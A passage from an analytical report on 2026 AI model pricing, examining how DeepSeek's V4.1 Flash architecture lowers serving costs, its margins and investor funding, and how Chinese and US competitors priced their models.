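A context of one million tokens therefore takes up 0.89 gigabytes of HBM, compared with roughly 3.6 gigabytes on V4-Flash.

The disk cache shrank to about an eighth of its size in V4, because DeepSeek removed nearly half of the data and shrank the rest to a quarter. The removed data was the detailed results for the last 128 tokens of each prompt and answer. Customers' requests rarely needed these for more than a few minutes, while the results for the whole text stayed useful much longer. DeepSeek now keeps the detailed results in a pool made up of a tenth of each server's main memory, where they expire within minutes.

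If a customer returns after the short-lived results have expired, DeepSeek has to rebuild them. Rebuilding them exactly would mean reprocessing thousands of tokens, so DeepSeek reprocesses only the last 128 and accepts an approximation. Answer quality barely changed in its tests, but DeepSeek acknowledges that the approximation could still cause errors in untested situations.

These changes mainly lower the cost of cached input. The cached rate has to cover disk space, data transfer to a GPU and GPU memory, but hardly any computation. DeepSeek keeps cached results for at least 72 hours, so it needs enough disk space for at least three days of customers' text.

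### The cost of writing

The new design saves less on output. V4.1 Flash uses more active parameters than V4-Flash to generate each token, so other changes have to offset the extra computation.

One of them is the smaller cache. A GPU generates answers to many requests at once. At each step it loads the model's parameters from memory and uses them for the whole batch, so the cost per token falls as the batch grows. Each request also needs memory for its own cache, so a smaller cache lets more long requests fit on the same GPUs.

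The model also uses less computation to search long texts. Most layers read only 512 stored entries for each token they process. In the decoder, one layer scans the whole text and selects up to 16,384 positions, and later layers search only those. DeepSeek calculates that the computation per output token rises by only a quarter when the context grows from 4,000 tokens to one million.

Finally, a small attached model called DSpark predicts the next five tokens, and the main model checks the predictions in a single pass. The vLLM guide includes a benchmark setup with an assumed yield of about 3.5 tokens per pass. The V4 models had a component for the same purpose, so only part of this gain is new.

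| Change in V4.1 Flash | What it saves | Rate it can lower |
|---|---|---|
| Causal encoder–decoder | Nearly half of the computation on new input | Uncached input |
| Shared, 4-bit KV cache | Three quarters of the cache in GPU memory | Cached input; output, through larger batches |
| Short-lived results kept off the disk | Half of the remaining disk storage | Cached input |
| Shortlist search and DSpark | Computation and time per output token | Output |

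DeepSeek's September price cuts followed the same order, with the largest on cached input and the smallest on output. This supports DeepSeek's explanation, but costs clearly did not determine its prices. Before August, it charged slightly less for cached input on V4-Flash than it later charged on V4.1 Flash, even though V4-Flash's cache took up eight times as much disk space.

The larger model also adds costs. Its files take up 511 gigabytes, compared with 160 for V4-Flash, and vLLM recommends at least 614 gigabytes of GPU memory, which means four of Nvidia's GB200 chips or eight of the older H200. Lookup tables for short word sequences make up over a third of the files, and a provider can move them to cheaper main memory. It still has to fill several expensive GPUs with paying requests to achieve the low cost per token. In its launch notice, DeepSeek invited companies planning to run the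 model on 2,000 GPUs and a storage cluster to get in touch.

### What customers get for the price

In DeepSeek's own tests, V4.1 Flash made its largest gains in agent work. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, a set of long tasks at a computer's command line, it solved 30.0%, compared with 7.6% for V4-Flash and 11.8% for V4-Pro. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solved 43.3%. On Automation-Bench, which covers office workflows, V4.1 Flash scored 54.8% and Opus 5 scored 50.3%. DeepSeek also says the model can complete over 95% of real-world tasks, which is hard to reconcile with its results on the more difficult tests.

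V4.1 Flash still recalls fewer facts than the larger V4-Pro. Before the final stage of training, it answered 42.3% correctly on SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, compared with 55.2% for V4-Pro and 30.1% for V4-Flash. The October update further improved V4.1 Flash's agent work, raising its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 from 31.2% to 42.3%, above the score DeepSeek had listed for GPT-5.6 Sol.

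These scores depend on settings that also affect the bill. DeepSeek ran its main comparison at the maximum reasoning effort. When it raised the effort from 25 to 100 on its internal scale, the score on DeepSWE, a programming test, rose from 66.0% to 74.2%, but the model wrote about two and a half times as many tokens across DeepSeek's tests. Efforts of 60 to 80 gave most of the accuracy with less than half the tokens used at the maximum. The "high" setting in DeepSeek's API corresponds to 75, so a customer who chooses it over "max" can save more on output than the September price cut saved.

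The model's score also depends on the software that runs it. The 74.2% came from mini-SWE, a simple agent program that the test's official setup requires. The same model solved 69.8% with Anthropic's Claude Code and 65.6% with OpenAI's Codex.

Independent testers have found that V4.1 Flash stands out more for good value for money than for leading performance. Franzen reported similar early outside results at launch. V4.1 Flash's score of 40 on the Intelligence Index is not comparable with the 50 that Artificial Analysis (2026) gave V4-Flash-0731 in July, because the earlier score used an older version of the index.

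In August, an average task cost about 3 cents on V4-Flash. Artificial Analysis put the cost at 86 cents on Kimi K3 and $1.86 on GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web reported these figures in *DeepSeek's V4-Flash is the cheapest well-known AI model to run* but mistook them for the cost of the whole test suite. Artificial Analysis named DeepSeek's unusually large discount on cached input as a main reason for V4-Flash's low cost.

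The 3-cent figure is based on the rates before 16 August. With the same number of tokens of each kind, a task would cost between 3 and 6.5 cents on V4.1 Flash off-peak, depending on how much of the bill is output. At peak it would cost at most 13 cents, less than a sixth of the Kimi K3 figure. V4.1 Flash is not fast, however. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Reasoning, Max Effort) vs. Grok 4.5 (high)* reports that it took almost seven minutes per task at maximum effort, while xAI's Grok 4.5 took more than eight.

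### Prices at other hosts

Whether DeepSeek's price is subsidised depends on which costs it has to cover. Gross margin compares revenue with direct costs, such as the GPU time, electricity and storage used to answer requests. DeepSeek also pays for research, training and future hardware. The available evidence suggests that V4.1 Flash's price comfortably covers the direct costs and that investors pay for most of the rest.

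Third-party hosts' prices provide an outside check on whether DeepSeek's price covers its costs, because these hosts run the same published weights on hardware they have to pay for, and most have no stake in DeepSeek's success. On 8 October, the price tracker ModelIndex listed 31 providers of V4.1 Flash, from large cloud companies such as Alibaba to specialists such as DeepInfra and Fireworks. The table compares some of their rates per million tokens. The last two columns show the cost of two jobs priced earlier: the 50-million-token job, which is mostly cached input, and the million-token translation, which uses none.

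| Host | Cached input | Uncached input | Output | 50-million-token job | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, off-peak | $0.003 | $0.15 | $0.60 | $0.60 | $0.75 |
| DeepSeek, peak | $0.006 | $0.30 | $1.20 | $1.20 | $1.50 |
| DeepInfra | $0.004 | $0.14 | $0.42 | $0.55 | $0.56 |
| StreamLake | $0.003 | $0.144 | $0.576 | $0.58 | $0.72 |
| Relace | $0.01 | $0.018 | $1.00 | $1.02 | $1.02 |
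| Decart | $0.018 | $0.09 | $0.18 | $1.08 | $0.27 |
| Fireworks | $0.006 | $0.30 | $1.20 | $1.20 | $1.50 |
| DekaLLM | $0.005 | $0.12 | $2.40 | $1.57 | $2.52 |
| CoreWeave | $0.03 | $0.20 | $0.65 | $2.03 | $0.85 |
| Alibaba | $0.03 | $0.30 | $1.20 | $2.40 | $1.50 |

Providers with low input prices often charge more for something else. Relace charged an eighth of DeepSeek's off-peak rate for uncached input, but more than three times as much for cached input and two thirds more for output. DekaLLM also undercut DeepSeek on uncached input but charged four times as much for output. ModelIndex's summary listed the best price as 1.8 cents for input and 18 cents for output "via Relace", but no such offer existed, because the output price was Decart's.

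DeepInfra and StreamLake undercut DeepSeek's off-peak price on both jobs, and they charged the same at all hours. A customer in Beijing who works in the daytime would have paid either host less than half what DeepSeek charged. DeepSeek's advantage was greatest in cached input, for which Alibaba, Modal and CoreWeave charged ten times its off-peak rate. This made them expensive for agents even where their other rates were close to DeepSeek's.

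Part of the reason may be that hosts relying on standard software don't yet get the full benefit of the smaller cache. By vLLM's figures, four H200 GPUs have room for about 20 million tokens of cache, which works out to roughly 2,100 bytes per token on each GPU, more than twice DeepSeek's 890.

Hosts have been catching up quickly. DeepInfra at first offered a priority tier at 1.5 times its standard rates and a slower tier at 0.8 times. The prices of both tiers imply standard rates of 30 cents for uncached input, $1.20 for output and 6 cents for cached input. The 50-million-token job cost $3.90 at those rates, but by 8 October it cost 55 cents.

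So many companies would be unlikely to sell the model at or below DeepSeek's prices if every request lost them money. But the evidence is weaker than the number of hosts suggests. Fireworks and Baidu charged exactly DeepSeek's peak rates for all three kinds of token, so they probably copied its price list instead of setting prices from their own costs. Some hosts can also spend investors' money to win customers; DeepInfra, for example, recently raised $107 million. And no host paid to train the model on 45 trillion tokens, so their prices can show only that DeepSeek's rates are realistic for running it.

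### DeepSeek's own margins

DeepSeek first published figures on its costs in March 2025, for its V3 and R1 models. Over 24 hours it had used an average of 226.75 servers with eight Nvidia H800 GPUs each, according to The Decoder. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU per hour, that came to $87,072 a day:

226.75 × 8 × 24 × $2 = $87,072

If DeepSeek had billed every token at R1's prices, it would have taken in $562,027, according to Capital Brief's *China's DeepSeek reveals massive 'theoretical' margins*. The press reported the difference between that revenue and DeepSeek's cost as a profit margin of 545%, which is a percentage of cost. The gross margin, which is a percentage of revenue, is 84.5%.

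DeepSeek said at the time that its actual revenue was "substantially lower", because it charged less for V3 than for R1 and earned nothing from its website and app. The calculation also left out research, training and staff costs, and it used an assumed rental price for hardware instead of what DeepSeek actually spent.

The disclosure still provides a rough check on V4.1 Flash. One server could generate about 14,800 tokens a second and cost $16 an hour, so a million output tokens cost about 30 cents. DeepSeek now charges 60 cents off-peak for a million output tokens from V4.1 Flash, which uses less than half of R1's 37 billion active parameters when generating output. Agents work with much longer texts than users did in early 2025, and GPU rents have changed, but the gap between the price and the estimated cost leaves room for both changes.

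The Information's *DeepSeek's Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July* (Osawa and Liu, August 2026) reported that DeepSeek took in about 475 million yuan ($70.7 million) in the first seven months of 2026, roughly ten times its revenue for all of 2025. Its gross margin was 82.9% on the API business and 44.6% overall, according to The Standard's summary of the report. An earlier report by The Information, cited in PYMNTS's *DeepSeek Revenue Nears $500 Million as Chinese AI Startup Eyes IPO*, put the margin on the flagship V4 model at 70% to 80%.

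These margins predate V4.1 Flash, but they are stronger evidence for that reason, because DeepSeek's prices were lower then. From late April to July, it sold V4-Flash at rates below those of September for every kind of token. The 50-million-token job cost the customer 42 cents, and if the average API margin applied, serving it cost DeepSeek about 7 cents. In September the same job brought in 60 cents off-peak, so DeepSeek would have lost money on it only if the direct cost had risen more than eightfold. The new model needs less computation for reading, less storage, and only moderately more computation for writing.

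The 82.9% margin is an average over all API customers and several models, and Flash may have earned less than the rest. The figure comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters while DeepSeek was raising money, when a high margin was good publicity. It also depends on how DeepSeek divides the cost of shared hardware among its API, its chatbot and its research. Even at half that margin, API customers would have paid more than their requests cost to serve.

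The gross margin for the whole company was lower, at 44.6%, which implies direct costs of about 263 million yuan. Even if all of DeepSeek's revenue had come from the API, serving the API would have cost only 81 million. At least 182 million therefore went to something else, most likely the free chatbot. On these figures, API customers helped to subsidise the chatbot's users.

### What investors pay for

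DeepSeek's revenue covers only a small part of its total spending. From January to July it spent about 11 billion yuan on AI infrastructure, 23 times its revenue, according to 张 in *报道：DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍，API毛利率达82.9%*, a report for a Chinese financial news site. The spending included both rented servers and DeepSeek's own chips. The net loss was only 715 million yuan, presumably because accounting rules spread the cost of purchased chips over several years. V4.1 Flash's token price would be far too low if it had to cover all this hardware as DeepSeek bought it.

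Investors have made up the difference. DeepSeek's first outside funding round closed in June at about 51 billion yuan, according to *消息称DeepSeek拟登陆科创板，聘请中信证券筹备IPO*, a news flash from the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in about 20 billion. Tencent, which runs the messaging app WeChat, invested about 10 billion, and the battery maker CATL and affiliated funds invested about 5 billion.

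DeepSeek then sought another 50 billion yuan. It raised $15 billion (about 100 billion yuan), nearly double the target, according to the Wall Street Journal report summarised in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026). The two rounds together would pay for about eight years of infrastructure at the early 2026 rate of spending, but DeepSeek plans to spend more.

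With that much money, DeepSeek could afford to sell below cost, but the funding does little to explain the September cut. DeepSeek resumed its second funding round in August, the same month it raised its prices sharply. If it had been using investors' money to buy customers, it would be unlikely to have doubled the rates of its most popular model halfway through. Semafor read the August warning as a sign that DeepSeek needed to earn money.

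Tencent's role is also limited. It was the largest outside investor in the first round, but its 10 billion yuan bought less than 3% of a company valued at more than 350 billion. 黄 (2026) reports in *冲刺IPO的DeepSeek并不缺钱*, an article on DeepSeek's finances, that most first-round investors hold their shares through partnerships that Liang controls, have no votes and cannot sell for five years. Tencent's office and programming assistants, WorkBuddy and CodeBuddy, were launch partners for V4.1 Flash, and 刘 reported that Tencent advertised an exclusive joint launch in China and a two-week promotion. Tencent had a commercial interest in cheap tokens for these assistants, but there is no sign that it set or subsidized DeepSeek's public prices.

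A planned stock market listing gives DeepSeek a better reason to keep prices low. On 9 September, the day DeepSeek announced the new rates, Reuters reported that the company had hired CITIC Securities to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, a board for technology companies, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO* (2026). In June, China's securities regulator opened one of the board's listing routes to developers of large AI models, as Global Times' *China's top securities regulator to expand support for IPOs in AI field* (2026) reported. The route suits companies that do not yet have a settled way to make a profit. Among other things, applicants must show that customers use their products on a large scale, which low prices encourage.

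To justify its valuation, however, DeepSeek needs much more revenue as well as more users. 张 (2026), in *DeepSeek冲刺IPO，Kimi们可能要重新定价了*, an analysis for the business site Huxiu, expected the company's 2026 revenue to be 814 million yuan. A valuation of 500 billion yuan is 614 times that amount, compared with 193 times for Z.ai, a Chinese rival already listed in Hong Kong.

DeepSeek may already be getting both. The company research site Sacra put its annualised revenue at $500 million in August and $1 billion in September. The September figure works out to about $83 million for the month, more than DeepSeek earned in the first seven months of the year combined. No other source confirms it. If it is roughly right, the estimate of 814 million yuan for the whole year was far too low, and usage grew fast enough to make up for the lower prices.

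The summer's shortage of computing power makes the price cut harder to explain. A company that cannot serve all its customers normally has no reason to attract more, and a low price can mean giving up what others would pay for the same GPU time. DeepSeek may have accepted the strain to gain customers before the listing. But its capacity had also grown, because new chips had arrived over the summer and V4.1 Flash can serve more long requests on each GPU. DeepSeek also cut the price of output least, which needs more computation on the new model than on the old, and kept charging double during Chinese office hours, when its servers were busiest.

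## How Chinese competitors priced their models

When DeepSeek cut its prices on 10 September, Z.ai and Alibaba had already been selling small models for two weeks at lower rates for new input and output. DeepSeek still charged much less than either for cached input. Chinese prices had mostly risen in the first half of 2026. From late August, prices for small models fell, while the largest models stayed expensive.

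The table gives the main list prices in yuan per million tokens for cached input, uncached input and output, in that order. The last two columns show what the 50-million-token job and the million-token translation cost at those rates. Kimi K3's input rates and MiMo-V2.6-Flash's cached input rate are converted from dollars at 15 cents to the yuan, the ratio in DeepSeek's September price list.

| Date (2026) | Model | Rates in yuan | 50-million-token job | Translation |
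|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 July | Tencent Hy3 | 0.25 / 1 / 4 | 15.50 | 5.00 |
| Mid-July | Moonshot Kimi K3 | 2 / 20 / 100 | 170.00 | 120.00 |
| 14 August | Z.ai GLM-5.3 | 2.3 / 8 / 28 | 137.00 | 36.00 |
| 16 August | DeepSeek V4-Flash, off-peak | 0.05 / 1.5 / 4.5 | 6.25 | 6.00 |
| 26 August | Z.ai GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.23 / 0.8 / 2.8 | 13.70 | 3.60 |
| 26 August | Alibaba Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.1 / 0.8 / 2.7 | 7.15 | 3.50 |
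| 28 August | Tencent Hy4 preview | 0.3 / 6 / 18 | 30.00 | 24.00 |
| 10 September | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | 0.02 / 1 / 4 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| 10 September | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, peak | 0.04 / 2 / 8 | 8.00 | 10.00 |
| 22 September | Xiaomi MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 0.02 / 1 / 2 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 22 September | Xiaomi MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 0.025 / 3 / 6 | 7.25 | 9.00 |
| 16 November | Tencent Hy4 flash | 0.02 / 0.5 / 2 | 2.50 | 2.50 |

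### Rising prices until August

Z.ai raised its API prices by 83% in the first quarter of 2026, and API use still grew by 400%, according to *智谱和MiniMax，进入“低价增长”时代*, an analysis 钛媒体 published two days after DeepSeek's cut. By the end of August, Z.ai's average selling price was about 101% higher than at the start of the year. 钛媒体 explained that Z.ai's GLM models had moved into programming and agent work, for which customers would pay more. The average covers the whole platform, so it also rises when customers move to a more expensive model, and does not mean that Z.ai doubled the price of any one model.

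Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in mid-July with 2.8 trillion parameters, cost 100 yuan per million output tokens, more than three times as much as its predecessor K2.6. 吕 (2026), in *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全*, saw Chinese developers shifting strategy from winning market share with low prices to charging for what their models could do. US companies were cutting prices at the same time. The article cites an estimate that the average Chinese output price rose from about 12.2 yuan in the first quarter of 2025 to 21.9 yuan in the second quarter of 2026. An average like this can rise just because developers add large, expensive models, so it is a poor measure of what a customer with unchanged needs had to pay.

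Some companies kept their prices low. On 6 July, Tencent priced its Hy3 model at 1 yuan for uncached input and 4 yuan for output, less than it had charged for the preview version, according to 财经网's *腾讯混元Hy3发布* (2026). In June, Xiaomi was charging 3 yuan for uncached input and 6 yuan for output on its large MiMo-V2.5-Pro. Its cached rate was 0.025 yuan, according to IT之家's *小米发布MiMo-V2.5-Pro UltraSpeed模式，3倍价格10倍输出体验* (2026). DeepSeek was then charging the same rates for V4-Pro, which suggests that one company had matched the other's prices.

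### The cheap models of late August

DeepSeek's price rise of 16 August gave its rivals a chance to win users. Use of V4-Flash afterwards fell by half on OpenCode, a platform that offers programmers models from many developers, according to 晚点LatePost's *智谱推出对标DeepSeek的轻量旗舰模型，由10万国产卡支持*. 晚点LatePost contrasted this with a leaked recording in which DeepSeek's founder said that demand for intelligence was not sensitive to price.

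Customers may have been less sensitive to ordinary price differences than the drop suggests. In the second half of August, OpenCode and OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many providers, were also offering an anonymous model called Ox Alpha for free. It processed more than 50 trillion tokens in five days, and some of V4-Flash's users probably switched to it.

Ox Alpha turned out to be GLM-5.3-Flash, which Z.ai released under its own name on 26 August. Z.ai charged 0.8 yuan for uncached input, 2.8 yuan for output and 0.23 yuan for cached input, each a tenth of the rate for its large GLM-5.3. It halved all three prices for the first two weeks. Z.ai claimed that the model cost a fortieth as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. That matches the 97.5% price reduction in the headline of 智东西's *连夜实测智谱GLM-5.3-Flash* (2026), although Z.ai had not cut any existing price by that much.

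Z.ai attributed the low price to a new design. The model has 320 billion parameters and uses 18 billion of them for each token. It has 45 layers, about half as many as the similarly sized GLM-4.5. According to *智谱发布今日上线并开源多模态模型GLM-5.3-Flash* (杨, 2026), attention, the step that relates each token to the rest of the text, takes on average about a third as much computation per layer as in GLM-5.3, and the KV cache per layer is less than a quarter as large. Z.ai served the model on more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips and said the cost per token matched that of mainstream Nvidia GPUs. Some users had refused to believe that Ox Alpha came from Z.ai because they thought the company lacked the computing power.

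*GLM-5.3-Flash pricing* (Adi, 2026) gives list prices outside China of 15 cents for uncached input, 50 cents for output and 3 cents for cached input. At an exchange rate of 15 cents to the yuan, foreign customers paid about 25% more than Chinese ones for uncached input and 19% more for output, but 13% less for cached input. The model always reasons before it answers, so customers cannot save on output by turning reasoning off.

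Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Flash on the same day. It charged the same as Z.ai for uncached input and slightly less for output. Its cached rate of 0.1 yuan was less than half of Z.ai's. Alibaba Cloud's *qwen3.8-flash* lists no separate prices for busy hours. Customers who explicitly store a particular text in the cache pay 1.25 yuan per million tokens, about 50% more than for ordinary input. DeepSeek's price list has no such charge.

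Alibaba's large model, Qwen3.8-Max, cost $2 for uncached input, 25 cents for cached input and $6 for output, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI. Its output price was about 15 times that of the Flash model. Like Z.ai, Alibaba had entered the low end of the market while keeping a high price for its top model.

Tencent followed on 28 August with Hy4 preview, a 770-billion-parameter model. It cost 6 yuan for uncached input, 18 yuan for output and 0.3 yuan for cached input, according to 魏 (2026) in *腾讯混元 Hy4 preview发布*. That was much more than Hy3 cost. Users of Tencent's own office and programming assistants could try it free for two weeks, according to IT168's *腾讯混元 Hy4 preview发布，稳居开源模型第一梯队* (2026). On 1 September Tencent added a lightweight version, compressed from nearly 1.5 terabytes to about 214 gigabytes, which 第一财经's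 *腾讯混元宣布推出Hy4 preview轻量版* (2026) described as good enough for everyday coding help and long documents. The smaller size makes the model much easier to run on one's own hardware. Tencent did not release a small model priced to match V4.1 Flash until November.

On the day DeepSeek cut its prices, two other Chinese models cost the same as V4.1 Flash at its new peak rates and twice as much as it did off-peak. Franzen listed MiniMax-M3, from the Hong Kong-listed developer MiniMax, at 30 cents for uncached input and $1.20 for output. LongCat-2.0, from the food delivery company Meituan, cost the same under a temporary discount of about 60% from its standard prices of 75 cents and $2.95.

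All these launches and discounts came before 10 September, too early to be responses to DeepSeek's cut, which may well have been a response to them. DeepSeek had just lost users on OpenCode, and even off-peak it was charging over 50% more than Z.ai and Alibaba for uncached input and output. DeepSeek itself cited only the new model's efficiency. The timing was good for DeepSeek in any case, because Z.ai's half-price offer was due to end around 9 September. That would have doubled Z.ai's price for the 50-million-token job from 6.85 to 13.70 yuan in the same week that DeepSeek's off-peak price fell from 6.25 to 4 yuan.

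### Where the prices differed

By then, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba charged similar prices for their small models, except for cached input. Uncached input cost 0.8 to 1 yuan and output 2.7 to 4 yuan, at DeepSeek's off-peak rates. Cached input ranged from 0.02 to 0.23 yuan, a more than elevenfold difference. 钛媒体 made the same observation on 12 September.

Which of the three was cheapest therefore depended mainly on how much of the input came from the cache. Suppose a customer sends two tokens of new input for every token of output, as in the 50-million-token job, and *n* cached tokens along with them. For each million tokens of output, the whole bill in yuan is:

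DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak: 0.02*n* + (2 × 1) + 4 = 0.02*n* + 6

Alibaba Qwen3.8-Flash: 0.1*n* + (2 × 0.8) + 2.7 = 0.1*n* + 4.3

Z.ai GLM-5.3-Flash: 0.23*n* + (2 × 0.8) + 2.8 = 0.23*n* + 4.4

DeepSeek becomes cheaper than Z.ai when *n* exceeds 7.6, which means about 79% of all input is cached. It becomes cheaper than Alibaba when *n* exceeds 21, or about 91% cached. Agents are usually well above both thresholds, while a chatbot that answers single questions may reach neither. At DeepSeek's peak rates, the thresholds rise to about 95% and 98.5%. A Chinese company whose agents work in the daytime could therefore save money with Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash even with 98% of its input cached.

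By the same calculation, GLM-5.3-Flash was cheaper than the old V4-Flash at off-peak list prices only if less than about 90% of the input was cached. This qualifies 晚点LatePost's August statement that GLM-5.3-Flash was cheaper in the great majority of ordinary uses. For the 50-million-token job, it cost more than twice as much as V4-Flash. Even after DeepSeek raised its prices in August, it remained the cheaper choice for many agents.

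Z.ai's high cached rate may partly reflect its costs. When Z.ai compared GLM-5.3-Flash with GLM-5.3, V4-Flash and Kimi K3, GLM-5.3-Flash needed the least computation for attention but did not have the smallest cache. Its cache was only slightly larger than the smallest, though, and Z.ai charged almost five times DeepSeek's August off-peak rate for cached input. Z.ai apparently chose to earn more on cached text and less on the rates that customers see first.

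### After DeepSeek's cut

The first notable price change by a Chinese competitor after 10 September was an increase. On 18 September Z.ai released GLM-5.3-FlashX, which writes up to 200 tokens a second, five times as fast as the ordinary Flash model, at 2.5 times the price. 第一财经's *智谱发布GLM-5.3-FlashX 扩算力、提速度、提定价* (2026) linked the launch to an expansion of Z.ai's computing power. At full speed, FlashX would write 100,000 tokens in about 8 minutes instead of 42. If the 2.5-fold increase applies to output tokens, they would cost 0.70 yuan instead of 0.28. A programmer waiting for the result would probably pay the higher price, but a company that processes documents overnight has little reason to.

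Xiaomi had already charged extra for speed in June, when it sold a version of MiMo-V2.5-Pro that ran about ten times faster for three times the price. It offered the service for only two weeks and made customers apply because it didn't have enough fast hardware. Selling a faster version lets a provider charge more for a model whose ordinary version has cheap competitors.

On 22 September Xiaomi released the MiMo-V2.6 models at the same prices as the V2.5 series. The Flash model cost 1 yuan (14 cents) for uncached input and 2 yuan (28 cents) for output. The larger Pro model cost 3 and 6 yuan, with a 99% discount on cached input, according to IT之家's *小米MiMo-V2.5-Pro模型今日下线，替换为V2.6-Pro后将支持多模态理解* (2026). ModelIndex's *MiMo-V2.6-Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026) still listed those dollar rates for Flash on 4 December, along with a cached rate of 0.3 cents.

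Xiaomi's prices were again almost identical to DeepSeek's from before the August increase, now for the small model as well as the large one. The 50-million-token job cost 3 yuan on MiMo-V2.6-Flash, the same as on V4-Flash in July. Xiaomi had not raised its prices when DeepSeek did in August, so it undercut V4.1 Flash without lowering any price. It also charged the same rates all day.

The Pro model put more pressure on DeepSeek. According to *'Better than DeepSeek'* (Franzen, 2026), it scored higher on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index than any other open-weight model, seven points above V4.1 Flash. The 50-million-token job cost 7.25 yuan on it, slightly less than on V4.1 Flash at peak, so a customer with a heavily cached workload could buy a stronger model from Xiaomi for less during Chinese office hours. For a translation, V4.1 Flash was much cheaper off-peak. Xiaomi's own service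 was slow, though, at least for its Flash model. ModelIndex measured 29 tokens a second there in December, compared with 164 at the Canadian company Cohere, which sold the same model at the same rates.

Moonshot continued to build very large models. In late October, it presented Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has three trillion parameters, according to IT-Times' *KI-Markt im Umbruch* (2026).

Tencent made the clearest price cut after September. On 16 November it released Hy4 flash at 0.5 yuan for uncached input, 2 yuan for output and 0.02 yuan for cached input, according to 凤凰网's *腾讯混元Hy4 flash发布* (2026). The first two rates were half those of Hy3, a somewhat larger model from July. The cached rate was 92% lower than Hy3's and equal to DeepSeek's off-peak rate. 钛媒体's *腾讯混元发布Hy4 flash，单任务成本降至Hy4二十分之一* reported that Tencent also made the model free until the end of November, and that Hy4 flash's KV cache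 was a sixth the size of Hy4's. A smaller cache was also central to DeepSeek's explanation of its own price cut.

Tencent said that Hy4 flash cost an eighth as much per task as V4.1 Flash on WorkIndex, its internal test of office work. The price lists explain only part of that difference. Off-peak, Hy4 flash cost the same as V4.1 Flash for cached input and half as much for everything else, so the same tokens would cost at least half as much with Hy4 flash. For the cost per task to be an eighth, V4.1 Flash must have used roughly four times as many tokens, or twice as many if Tencent used peak rates. This is possible if Tencent ran V4.1 Flash at its highest reasoning effort, but a customer who chose a lower effort would see a smaller difference. Tencent also designed the test. It recommended Hy4 flash for searches, documents and slides, and the larger Hy4 for long software projects.

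Tencent compared itself with DeepSeek, but reports of the launch do not say that it lowered its price because of DeepSeek. Coverage of Xiaomi's launch compared prices with foreign models, which were reported to be 20 to 60 times as expensive for the same ability. Z.ai cited its architecture, its chips and Claude Opus 4.8. 晚点LatePost, not Z.ai, described GLM-5.3-Flash as a model built to compete with V4-Flash. The evidence that these companies were responding to DeepSeek is therefore their prices, especially Tencent's choice of the same cached rate two months after the cut.

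### How easily customers can switch

Chinese providers have made it easy for developers to switch from a competitor. Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Alibaba all accept requests in the format of OpenAI's API, so a developer can keep most of an existing program. According to 钛媒体, the developer replaces the API key, which identifies the customer, and the web address the program sends requests to, then tests the new model's accuracy, speed and stability. Alibaba also supports Anthropic's format, and Qwen3.8-Flash works inside Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two widely used programming agents.

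Testing takes longer than changing the address, because two models can accept the same request and handle it differently. Xiaomi's customers faced this problem without switching providers. From 14 October, Xiaomi redirected requests for its V2.5 models to their V2.6 successors, and a week later it retired the old ones. When the new models reason before answering, they ignore two common settings that control how varied the output is. The smaller model's default maximum answer length also rose from 32,768 to 131,072 tokens, so customers who relied on the old default could be billed for answers up to four times as long.

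Caching also gives customers a reason to stay with one provider for the length of a job, because a new provider has no stored results for the text. When an agent with a 500,000-token context moves to DeepSeek, its first request costs 0.50 yuan off-peak, as much as fifty later reads from the cache. That is a small sum if the agent moves once, but a developer who sends each request to whichever provider is cheapest at that moment could lose most of the cached discount that made DeepSeek worth choosing.

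Many foreign companies have rules against sending data to servers in China, which Franzen mentioned as an obstacle to using Xiaomi's API. These companies can use open-weight models through hosts outside China. Cohere, for example, hosts MiMo-V2.6-Flash. Alibaba offers Qwen3.8-Flash in deployments limited to the United States or the European Union, which cost 37% more for uncached input, 27% more for output and 17% more for cached input.

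The US deployment is limited to 2.5 million tokens a minute. If cached text counts towards the limit, an agent with a 500,000-token context could send only five requests a minute. A customer who needs more capacity than that might stay with a more expensive provider.

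## How US companies priced their models

On 22 September 2026, twelve days after DeepSeek's cut, OpenAI began selling GPT-6 Luna, a small model that cost less than V4.1 Flash for uncached input and output, even off-peak. DeepSeek still charged less for cached input, so V4.1 Flash remained cheaper for most agents outside peak hours. US companies had been lowering the prices of their small models since July, but at the end of September the most capable models from OpenAI and Anthropic still cost $10 for uncached input and $50 for output.

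The table gives standard list prices in dollars per million tokens for cached input, uncached input and output, in that order. The last two columns show what the 100-step agent job and the million-token translation cost at those rates. OpenAI's rates come from its price lists and, for July, from a post on its developer forum, *Sol now costs over 20% less*. Anthropic's come from a comparison in *Claude Opus 5.5* (Vonk, 2026). Both companies also charge for storing text in the cache, which would add 3% to 7% to the cost of the agent job.

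| Date (2026) | Model | Rates in dollars | Agent job | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.50 / 5 / 30 | $8.43 | $35.00 |
| Early July | GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.10 / 1 / 6 | $1.69 | $7.00 |
| Summer | Claude Opus 5 | 0.50 / 5 / 25 | $8.18 | $30.00 |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna, new price | 0.02 / 0.20 / 1.20 | $0.34 | $1.40 |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol, promotion | 0.40 / 4 / 20 | $6.55 | $24.00 |
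| Around 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.25 / 10 / 50 | $7.60 | $60.00 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 1 / 10 / 50 | $16.36 | $60.00 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna | 0.01 / 0.10 / 0.50 | $0.16 | $0.60 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol | 0.20 / 2 / 10 | $3.27 | $12.00 |
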